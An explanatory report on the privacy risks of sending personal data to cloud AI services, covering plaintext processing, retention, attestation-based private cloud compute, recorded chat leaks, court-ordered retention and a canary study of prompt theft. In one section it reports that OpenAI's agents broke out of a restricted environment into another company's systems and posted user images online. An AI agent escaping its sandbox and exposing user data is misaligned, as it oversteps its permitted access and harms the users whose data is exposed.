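# Privacy of cloud-hosted AI: the risks of sending personal data to a model, and how private cloud compute tries to remove them

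## What happens to a prompt on a cloud server, and who can read it

Cloud-hosted AI runs on a company's servers, and people use it over the internet. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, their phone or laptop sends the text, called the *prompt*, to a data centre. There, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) writes the answer. Engineers call running a trained model on a request *inference*. The company that runs the model, or hosts it for another company, is the *provider*.

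A model can normally process a request only in *plaintext* (unencrypted, readable form), so the provider's machines must hold it in that form, and whoever controls those machines, lawfully or otherwise, can usually read it. People send these services medical letters, contracts and accounts of their marriages. Private cloud compute is a family of server designs, led by Apple's, that aim to let the model use such data while keeping it from the provider and its staff. This section follows one prompt through an ordinary service without these protections to show what the designs have to fix.

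### From the phone to the backup

Suppose a user pastes in a cardiologist's letter containing a name, a date of birth, a diagnosis and a list of drugs, and asks for a summary in plain words. Those who might read it are outside attackers, the provider's staff and contractors, the cloud host (the company that owns the computers, often not the provider), and other customers whose requests run on the same machines. Courts or police might also read it, because they can compel whoever holds a copy to hand it over. Which of them can reach the letter depends on where it is in the system.

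The phone sends the letter over a connection encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser). Someone on the same café Wi-Fi sees scrambled data and can learn about the letter only from the data's size and timing.

TLS protects the letter only until it reaches the machine at the other end of the connection. In a large service that machine is usually a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers and typically decrypts them on the way. The letter is then in plaintext before it reaches the model, on a machine that may belong to another company. According to OpenAI's data guide for customers of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model), requests to its US and European addresses are decrypted by a service of Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other firms. The people who operate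 a load balancer could read what passes through it, and so could an intruder. *Private Cloud Compute*, the post in which Apple introduced its system of that name, also warns that such a machine may log thousands of requests in bulk during a troubleshooting session.

The application server then looks up the user's account, fetches earlier messages in the conversation, adds the provider's standing instructions and passes everything on. All of this is in plaintext in the server's memory, where engineers with administrator rights on the machine can reach it, as can the cloud host. OpenAI (2026) lists Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as sub-processors that supply cloud infrastructure and process customer data. A host typically runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and sits beneath them. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi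 (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, that a cloud company with hypervisor access can read a user's context in plaintext whatever protections the application has, though this is not evidence that any host has done so.

From there the text goes to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model. Software splits the letter into tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed table. It then replaces each of those numbers with a long list of numbers that the model processes layer by layer. Anyone with the table can turn the token numbers back into the letter, so the conversion does not protect it as encryption would. The model also saves intermediate results, known as key/value tensors, so that it need not reprocess the whole text for each new word. OpenAI may keep these, encrypted, on the GPU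 machine for up to 24 hours to speed up repeat requests, while Anthropic, in *API and data retention*, promises to hold them only in memory and delete them promptly when the cache expires. One GPU usually serves many people at once, so their data sits in the same memory, and only correct software keeps one user's data out of another's answer.

The provider may keep copies of the prompt after the summary reaches the phone. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Automatic classifiers look for misuse, and people outside the company may see what they flag. OpenAI lists the outsourcing firms TaskUs and Accenture as content moderators that may receive samples of flagged material. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even if a customer has negotiated a stricter arrangement.

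A cardiologist's letter is unlikely to trigger a misuse filter, but consumer services also sample chats to improve quality. Google, in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), tells users that human reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of chats, and asks them not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It disconnects chats from the account before contractors get them, but a name at the top of the letter would still identify the patient. If users switch off the activity setting, Google holds new chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its models unless the user sends feedback, though it may still involve human reviewers for safety.

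Providers also keep chat history, because users want it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for its consumer products. If the user uploaded the letter as a file and a copy was saved to their library, deleting the chat does not delete that copy. OpenAI's notes for enterprise customers add that backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days.

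Stored copies are usually encrypted on disk, but the provider normally holds the keys, so an employee with the right permissions, or an intruder using that employee's login, can read them. The police can also request them. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) promises to give US authorities the content of chats only on a valid warrant or its equivalent, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It also promises to notify the user first unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. On a valid request, it will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

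### Why the model needs plaintext

Encryption *in transit* protects data moving between machines, and encryption *at rest* protects data on a disk. OpenAI says its infrastructure runs on outside cloud providers and uses both, which is ordinary good practice. Neither protects data while a processor is working on it. Protection at that stage is called encryption *in use*, and the letter had none at the load balancer, on the application server or in the accelerator.

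Messaging apps avoid the problem with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The company that carries the message doesn't need to read it. Apple, which uses end-to-end encryption in iMessage, notes that it protects privacy precisely because it stops the service from computing on the data. A language model, however, has to compute on the data. Well-encrypted text looks like random noise, and a model run directly on it would produce only noise, so the server has to decrypt a message to summarise it. Cryptographers do have methods for computing on encrypted data, but Forough and colleagues put their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is too slow for a conversation with a large model. Running the model on the phone removes the server and works for smaller models. Apple does this where it can and sends requests that need a larger model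 to the cloud.

### What a promise is worth

Because the server must read the letter, the user depends on how the people running the server behave. Apple describes three problems with this. First, outsiders generally cannot verify a provider's claim that it does not log certain data, and the provider may be unable to guarantee it either, because a software update can accidentally add logging. Second, outsiders cannot see what software the server is running. Even if a service used only open-source code, a phone or browser has no widely available way to confirm that the server is running that code unmodified. Third, administrators log in with sweeping powers during an outage, and one who is hurrying to back up a live server can copy user data along with everything else. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials to get this access.

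Apple is promoting its own product as an alternative, so its account calls for some scepticism. But the account is consistent with the other companies' own documents, and academics with no stake in Apple's design reach a similar view. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptography and AI, that users today rely on the organisations running AI systems to enforce sound privacy policies, and that an operator could in principle quietly sell users' names and medical conditions to insurers.

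The strongest promise in common use is *zero data retention*. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep eligible API customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. The person with the cardiologist's letter would probably not qualify, because these arrangements are for organisations, and Anthropic expressly excludes its consumer plans. Zero retention also covers only the copies kept after processing, so the letter would still pass through the load balancer, the application server and the accelerator in plaintext.

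A provider can withdraw such a promise by changing its policy. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable class of models, under the rule in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Organisations with zero retention could keep it for other models, but most had to give it up to use the new ones. Anthropic has a serious reason for the rule, since some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, show up only when somebody can look across many requests. It also limits human access to a small set of approved reviewers and records each access in a log that they cannot alter. Courts can also require a provider to keep data. OpenAI has had to explain to users what one court order meant for their data, and its deletion rule makes an exception for whatever the law requires it to keep.

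An operator cannot break a technically enforced guarantee merely by deciding to, or by making a mistake under pressure. OpenAI has moved partway towards such a guarantee with Private Safety Processing. Automated systems check stored conversations for misuse, customers control the storage or its encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk. This protects the stored copy, but the August announcement describes no equivalent protection while the model is answering. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and protected hardware can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the difficulties.

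### Sealed hardware, and proof of what runs on it

On an ordinary computer, each lower layer of software can read the layers above it, so the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines it runs. The main tool for protecting data in use from this kind of access is the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of a machine that the hardware shields so that the rest of the machine and its administrator should be unable to read or alter its contents. Most phones have one to guard the face or fingerprint data that unlocks them. A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted so that the host can't read it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sell server chips with some form of this protection.

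A sealed box in a distant data centre is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether it is really there, or what is inside. *Remote attestation* deals with this. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards, gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to transmit patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. With the cardiologist's letter, and with invented values, a simple version goes like this:

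1. As the server starts, a security chip runs each piece of software through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different one if a single byte changes. The combined fingerprint is the *measurement*. Say it begins 9c41.
2. The server creates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the protected hardware. Anyone may have the public key, P, and whatever they lock with P only the private key can open.
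3. The chip signs a single statement, "measurement 9c41, public key P", with a signing key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then looks for 9c41 on a public list of software releases.
5. The phone finds it there, encrypts the letter with a fresh one-time key, encrypts that key with P, and sends both. The load balancer passes them along without being able to read either.

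Suppose an engineer adds one line of code that writes prompts to disk. The measurement changes to one beginning 07be, which is not on the list, so the phone sends nothing. The engineer could get 07be added to the list, and the phone would then accept it, but the altered release would be on the public record for researchers to find. The measurement and the key have to be in the same signed statement, because otherwise a dishonest operator could pair an honest server's measurement with the operator's own key and read every prompt.

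The list needs protection too, since an operator who could secretly edit it could briefly add a bad release and then remove it. A *transparency log* is a public, append-only list built so that others can detect whether an existing entry has been changed or removed. Apple's devices encrypt a request's key only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in such a log.

The chain of checks has to start with something the phone accepts without further proof, which engineers call the *root of trust*. In the example, this is the chip and the manufacturer's certificate. The *trusted computing base* is wider and includes all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the privacy promise to hold. Here that means the chip, the measured software and the phone's own checking code. The base no longer includes the load balancer, the hypervisor or the engineers' logins, which is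 most of the benefit of these checks. In many systems a separate service checks the evidence for the user, and that service is then part of the base too.

Attestation shows that particular code is running on genuine hardware, but not that the code is safe. Allen and colleagues imagine a medical question going to a model environment whose program forwards prompts to an insurance company. The channel is private, and the attestation would be valid because the machine is running exactly the software it reports. Only somebody who reads the software can catch this, and the phone just compares fingerprints. Forough and colleagues point out that attestation evidence is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it, so in practice most users rely on researchers to inspect what a provider publishes.

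The root of trust can fail as well. Allen and colleagues warn that a chip maker colluding with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake machine. This would not necessarily expose data in a TEE that is already running, but the fake machine could join a network undetected and receive whatever users sent to it. TEEs are also designed mainly to withstand hostile software, and much less to withstand a person with tools and access to the circuit board. Even if the cloud host can no longer read prompts through its hypervisor, users still depend on it to keep such a person out of the building.

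## Recorded leaks, retained chats and court orders

In the recorded cases, people got hold of others' AI conversations without physical access to the servers, usually because a company had left its storage open or released software with a bug. In other cases there was no break-in, but the provider had hired contractors to read chats or a judge had ordered it to keep chats that users had deleted.

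### Storage that anyone could open

302.ai sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported that anyone online could open one of its storage *buckets* (folders on a cloud company's machines, in this case Microsoft's). The bucket contained 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Most of the volume was pictures, video and sound, but more than 144,000 files were chat logs, which recorded each prompt and reply along with the time, model and cost. Some included dates of birth and home addresses that users had probably typed in. About 26,000 compressed archives held conversation summaries and documents that people had attached. The logs also included support chats from a well-known maker of sex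 dolls, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers saw no sign that criminals had copied the data, but they could not be certain how the bucket came to be open. They counted the exposed files rather than the people affected.

The companies whose models 302.ai resells had no part in this leak, and their privacy promises could not have prevented it, because OpenAI or Anthropic deleting a prompt on schedule does not remove an intermediary's copy. An intermediary was also responsible for the largest of these cases by number of messages. Chat & Ask AI is a phone app with more than 50 million users that passes their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security researcher who goes by Harry found that he could access 300 million messages from over 25 million of its users, according to 404 Media's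 *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. He downloaded only a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages. Users' files held their complete chat histories, and some of the messages were requests for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

The data was exposed because the app's maker, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for phone apps. Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user, and in this app every authenticated user could read everybody's data. Harry told Codeway on January 20, 2026, and the company reportedly fixed the error in all its apps within hours. Nobody outside Codeway knows how long the database had been open before that. Bondu, which makes an AI toy that talks to children, made a similar mistake. Security researchers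 found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to its web portal and read more than 50,000 children's chat logs, according to an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Bondu fixed the flaw.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model developer, also left a database open to the public. In January 2025, when its chatbot had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world, researchers at the security firm Wiz checked the company's public web addresses and within minutes found a database with no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could have changed the data as well as read it. DeepSeek secured the database within about an hour of hearing from Wiz. Wiz's chief technology officer said it had been so easy to find that other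 people had probably found it too.

WotNot, an Indian company that builds chatbots for businesses, left 346,381 files in an open storage bucket that Cybernews found in August 2024. The files included passport scans and medical records (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*). In September 2025 researchers described an open server that held 116 gigabytes of user logs from Vyro AI, which makes the image app ImagineArt. The logs covered only a few days, but they included the tokens that keep users signed in, which a thief could have used to take over accounts and read older chats. Search engines had indexed the server as early as February, so it may have been open for months (Today's General Counsel, *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*).

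Encryption at rest would have given little protection in these cases, because a cloud storage service automatically decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them, and these companies had accidentally given everyone that permission. They could have reliably protected users by not keeping the logs, or by encrypting them with keys that only the users held.

### Bugs that let one user read another's chats

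A service can secure its stored data properly and still leak it if a bug lets one person act as another. Researchers at the security firm Parameter found such a bug in ChatGPT in October 2026. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes it step by step.

ChatGPT lets users publish a conversation as a public link. Its Preview feature turns code in a chat into a small working web page. Since anyone could have written that code, ChatGPT runs the preview in an isolated frame at a separate web address, where it cannot read the main page. This barrier worked as intended, but the researchers' conversation also contained an interactive graph, which ChatGPT drew by loading a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive accepts messages that change its on-screen keyboard, and it did not check where they came from. The preview sent it a new keyboard layout with a fragment of a web page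 hidden inside. MathLive inserted the fragment into the main page, where the browser treated it as part of chatgpt.com. ChatGPT still blocked scripts from most other sites, but it allowed them from YouTube, and the researchers found a YouTube address that would return code of their choosing.

If a signed-in user opened the link, the attacker's code ran with that user's access. In the tests, the code listed the victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to an outside server. In the most reliable version, the victim had to click the Preview button once. In a later version, the preview opened by itself, and the researchers made that work three times in a separate account, in about four and a half seconds.

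Parameter reported the flaw on October 18 through OpenAI's *bug bounty* programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. OpenAI confirmed it on October 21, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), and raised its severity from P2 to P1, the company's most serious category. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that by October 26 both versions of ChatGPT's web page rejected the messages the attack relied on. OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". Parameter tested only on its own accounts and reports no use of the flaw by anyone else, though an outside firm would have had little chance of noticing such use.

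Protected hardware in the data centre would not have stopped this attack, because the code ran in the victim's browser and requested the chats just as the victim would have. A server that accepted the victim's requests would have sent the chats.

An earlier ChatGPT bug leaked data without any attacker. On March 20, 2023, some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. It traced the problem to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch data from an in-memory database over connections shared by many users. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it. A change that OpenAI made that day had caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users may also have seen the first message of somebody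 else's new conversation. The same bug could have shown strangers the names, email and billing addresses, and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI patched the library, added checks that a reply belonged to the user asking for it, and notified the people affected.

### Shared links that search engines found

In July 2025 *Fast Company* reported that nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches, some about users' mental health and relationships. The users had created share links and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable by search engines, though many probably thought they were just sending a link to a friend. OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day and worked with search engines to remove the results, but a researcher had already collected close to 100,000 shared chats, and neither OpenAI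 nor Google could delete those copies.

Three weeks later *Forbes* found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in search results. Pressing Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could index, without users ticking a box to allow it. xAI had put no warning on the button.

In July 2026, shared Claude chats containing résumés, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys also appeared in search results, according to International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026). An API key works like a password for a paid service, so a stranger who finds one can run up bills on its owner's account.

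These cases are arguably not leaks, since the users did publish the pages. But a user who makes a link for one colleague has agreed to much less than a user who posts on a public forum, and ordinary users could not easily have known that the link would be nearly as public as a post. The remedy is a clearer share button, since server security has no bearing on these cases.

### Images posted by OpenAI's own agents

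On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal training and testing systems had taken 53 images that users uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on public image-hosting sites. Agents are programs in which a model acts by itself, for example by running code or using websites. The links were not publicly listed, but anyone who had one could open the image. OpenAI found the images during a review that began after its agents broke out of a restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the image posting was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

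All the images came from people who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Before training, OpenAI removes account details and runs the data through Privacy Filter, a model that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. It therefore cannot link the images back to accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). This protects users from anyone who finds the images, but presumably OpenAI also cannot warn the people who uploaded them. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. It had got most of them taken down when it disclosed the leak and was still working on the rest.

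This incident also shows why training on user data matters for privacy even if nobody reads the data. An image uploaded for a single answer had become material in an internal system, where software that OpenAI did not fully control could access it.

### What providers do with the chats they keep

Most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The providers generally leave out business customers' data unless an administrator opts in, so someone using a free account at home usually has weaker protection than they would at work. ChatGPT users can opt out by switching off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

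The choice to allow training can affect how long a provider keeps a chat. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until the autumn of 2025, when it asked users to choose, with the switch already set to "on". If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years, in a form it has separated from their identity. Otherwise the 30-day limit still applies. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can shorten that to three months, but neither setting applies to chats that human reviewers have seen.

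In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described leaked OpenAI documents that made the extent of human review clearer. OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers. For each task, a contractor reads a real user's prompt (sometimes a whole conversation), summarises what the user wanted, and then rates and criticises several candidate replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but some tasks include a "user memories summary" of what the user has asked about before and sometimes where in the world they live. OpenAI applies Privacy Filter to these conversations too, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

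Cox saw real prompts, instruction guides and internal messages, which are stronger evidence than a former employee's complaint would be. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it private. The documents describe a programme working as OpenAI intended, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Nothing in the account suggests that a contractor misused a chat. The concern is that users don't expect people to read their chats, so they can't take those readers into account when deciding what to leave out.

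Advertising gives providers another reason to analyse chats. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements with American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It matches advertisements to the subject of the conversation and, unless the user turns personalisation off, to earlier chats. It promises not to show conversations to advertisers or sell them. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It launched the practice outside the EU, Britain and South Korea, without an opt-out, and said it would leave out subjects such as health, religion and politics. Advertisers don't read the chats in either case, but the companies' software must process them, which gives both companies a financial reason to keep their access.

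### Chats in court

The longest dispute over AI chats began as a copyright case in late 2023, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train their models. Other publishers joined later. They want to show what ChatGPT does with their work, and much of the evidence is in users' conversations.

On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing the exchange of evidence in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may well delete those chats, so normal deletion could destroy the most useful evidence. OpenAI replied that the order forced it to break its promise to users. The order covered chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention, but not Enterprise or education customers. One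 ChatGPT user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang refused. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's obligation to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and it went back to deleting them on its usual schedule, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved. For over four months before that, when a user deleted a chat containing something private, such as a cardiologist's letter, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI kept a copy under court order. OpenAI let only a small legal and security team access these copies.

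The next argument was over how many chats the publishers could see. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. It later offered to search the sample and hand over only chats involving the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. Wang reasoned that even chats that reproduce no articles are relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. She thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting who could see the chats protected users well enough.

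That is a reasonable balance by the normal standards of a lawsuit, and there is no public sign that any of the 20 million chats has leaked. But removing a name from an account record is easier than removing everything in a conversation that could identify the person who wrote it, as OpenAI acknowledges when describing its filter. The people who wrote the chats were also not parties to the case. OpenAI's promise to demand a warrant applies to requests from the authorities, but a newspaper that sues the company can obtain chats without one, through the ordinary exchange of evidence.

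On July 9, 2026, the *Times* and other publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quoted a lawyer for the *Daily News* accusing OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". On November 2, the publishers, who now claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a full trial), according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

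As the accusation about deleted logs shows, users who care about privacy want a provider to delete chats promptly, but the other side in a lawsuit may call that destruction of evidence. A provider that never stores chats has none to hand over, unless a court can compel it to change its system to start storing them.

Most people's chats are more likely to reach a court from their own devices than from the provider's servers. *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* identified a dozen recent legal proceedings in which chatbot logs appeared in public records. In many of them, investigators had taken the logs from the user's own device, so no change to the server would have made a difference. Chats can also reach a court through employers, because some business versions of ChatGPT and Claude let administrators see employees' chats and files. In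 a DuckDuckGo survey, 75% of respondents did not know or were unsure that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy and benefits from alarm about it, but the result is consistent with what people type into chatbots.

### What the case record leaves out

Companies have left chats on open servers, a bug has shown one customer's data to another, and a judge has ordered a company to keep chats it had promised to delete, so a provider can't dismiss any of these risks as hypothetical.

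The recorded cases give much less information about how often leaks happen. One open database held the messages of 25 million people, but ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, and nobody has a list of the AI services that kept their data safe. The nearest thing to a rate comes from Harry, the researcher who discovered the Chat & Ask AI leak. He built a tool to look for the same Firebase error in other apps and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. That proportion is alarming, but it covers only those 200 apps and one type of mistake. It would be wrong to apply it to OpenAI or Google, which employ large security teams.

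The record also depends on what outsiders can detect. Firms such as Wiz and Cybernews find open databases by scanning the internet, but no outsider can scan for an engineer who reads a customer's prompt during an outage or a cloud host that copies a server's memory. Private cloud compute mainly addresses these last two risks. The cases above include no example of either, but that is weak evidence that they are rare, because such an incident would leave traces only in logs that the provider or host controls.

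Statements that nobody misused the data have a similar weakness. Cybernews found no evidence of malicious access at 302.ai, and Parameter knew of no real attacks through shared links, but a competent thief would not have announced copying the files or chats. Sometimes a theft is discovered only because researchers have planted unique fake secrets, known as *canaries*, and waited for someone to use them. Researchers caught thefts this way this year and traced one exposure to MiniMax of China, which had exposed data even from users who had opted out of storage, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

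## The planted-secret test of AI providers in 2026

From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, put canaries (planted secrets) into nearly two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on November 19, Moore (2026) reported break-ins at three providers, further thefts of prompts, and companies that ignored zero-data-retention settings.

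### The companies behind one request

Developers who want to switch between models often send their requests to a *router*, a company such as OpenRouter that offers many models through one interface and passes each request to another firm. That firm may run the chosen model itself, or it may be a reseller that sends the request on again. On some marketplaces, sellers compete for each request and the cheapest one gets it.

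anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports, citing Dragos's post, that every company on the route can read the whole prompt and the whole answer. A zero-retention promise, however, binds only the company that receives the request. OpenRouter's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, says that OpenRouter neither controls nor is responsible for how models handle what users send. Thieves also attack the software that sits between applications and model providers. Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion at a gateway running LiteLLM, a program that fills this position much as a router does.

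### One secret in one prompt to one provider

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dragos used four kinds of bait: keys to an account at AWS (Amazon's cloud service), passwords for remote computers, web links, and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Dragos controlled the accounts and servers that anyone trying it would reach. The AWS keys worked, but they opened an empty account that logged every attempt.

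In an invented example, Dragos sends provider A a prompt containing key 1 and provider B the same prompt with key 2, and records the model, route and privacy setting for each. Five hours later, a rented server tries to log in to AWS with key 2. Amazon's log shows the attempt, and Dragos's records show that only the prompt to provider B contained that key. Nobody could have guessed a long random key, so somebody has read that prompt. If the leak had been on Dragos's own computers, key 1 would probably have turned up as well.

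This reasoning has a gap when the prompt reaches provider B through a router, because any company on the route could be the source. To narrow it down, Dragos built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes two of the methods Dragos used. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests. Each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, so the layers reveal the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

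A thief's use of a planted key can reveal the theft quickly. In a separate experiment, described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) left fake AWS keys in files on decoy servers. A thief took 53 of them over six days and tried to run Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds of each theft. A thief who has copied many prompts may take longer, because they must first search the prompts for keys.

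### Links and keys as evidence

A fetched link is the weakest of the signals. An assistant may open the link to answer the question, or a security filter may check it for malware. A fetch soon after the request therefore shows that a machine on the route extracted the link, but not that a person read the prompt or that anyone stored it. A fetch weeks later is stronger evidence of storage, because some system must have kept the link in the meantime. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request to the provider's search service. Those visits might come from a web crawler that adds every address it finds to its list, though few users would expect a private link to end up there.

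An attempt to use a key is much stronger evidence. NVIDIA tells security engineers that well-placed canaries produce few false alarms. Some security tools check whether a key they find still works, but they have no reason to then search the account for more passwords, as the thieves in this experiment did.

Dragos could not see anyone's logs, so it had to use what people later did with the secrets to infer that a reseller was keeping prompts. Anyone who enters a password that existed only in one prompt has seen at least part of that prompt.

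### Three break-ins

Intruders had got into three companies that host models, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. The companies were also handling real customers' requests, so Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too. This is an inference, because Dragos can track only its own planted secrets. But even a thief who just wanted keys would have had to search other people's prompts to find them.

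In the largest break-in, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, one per request, during a few short periods in late October. The thief got all of them. Some were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, and Dragos concluded that the thief was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies rightly treats this as Dragos's interpretation, not an established cause. If Dragos is right, even a provider that kept its zero-retention promise would have lost these prompts.

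In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests did carry a zero-retention flag. An intruder can copy a prompt before the provider deletes it, so these thefts do not prove that the providers broke their promise not to retain data.

The thief tried some keys within hours, searched the account for stored files and passwords, and attempted to add new users to keep access. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. If most of those calls involved the couple of hundred keys from October, the thief made roughly a hundred or more calls per key, so the total measures the thief's persistence rather than the number of stolen prompts. The same thief appears to have been inside two of the providers at once, because secrets sent to both turned up on one rented server at almost the same time.

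### Resellers that kept prompts, and a lab that opened links

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace that Dragos does not name, sellers offered models at the lowest prices and turned on request logging to collect the prompts. The cheapest seller wins each request, and a seller who values the prompts can afford to undercut an honest competitor. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tried several of the AWS keys.

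One of those keys had travelled through a different router, which was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Before then, a customer's prompt could have reached a stranger's laptop even if the customer had read the terms of the router and of every provider it listed. Dragos also found a seller quietly adding about 1,000 tokens of its own text to every prompt, so a company on the route can alter a request as well as read it.

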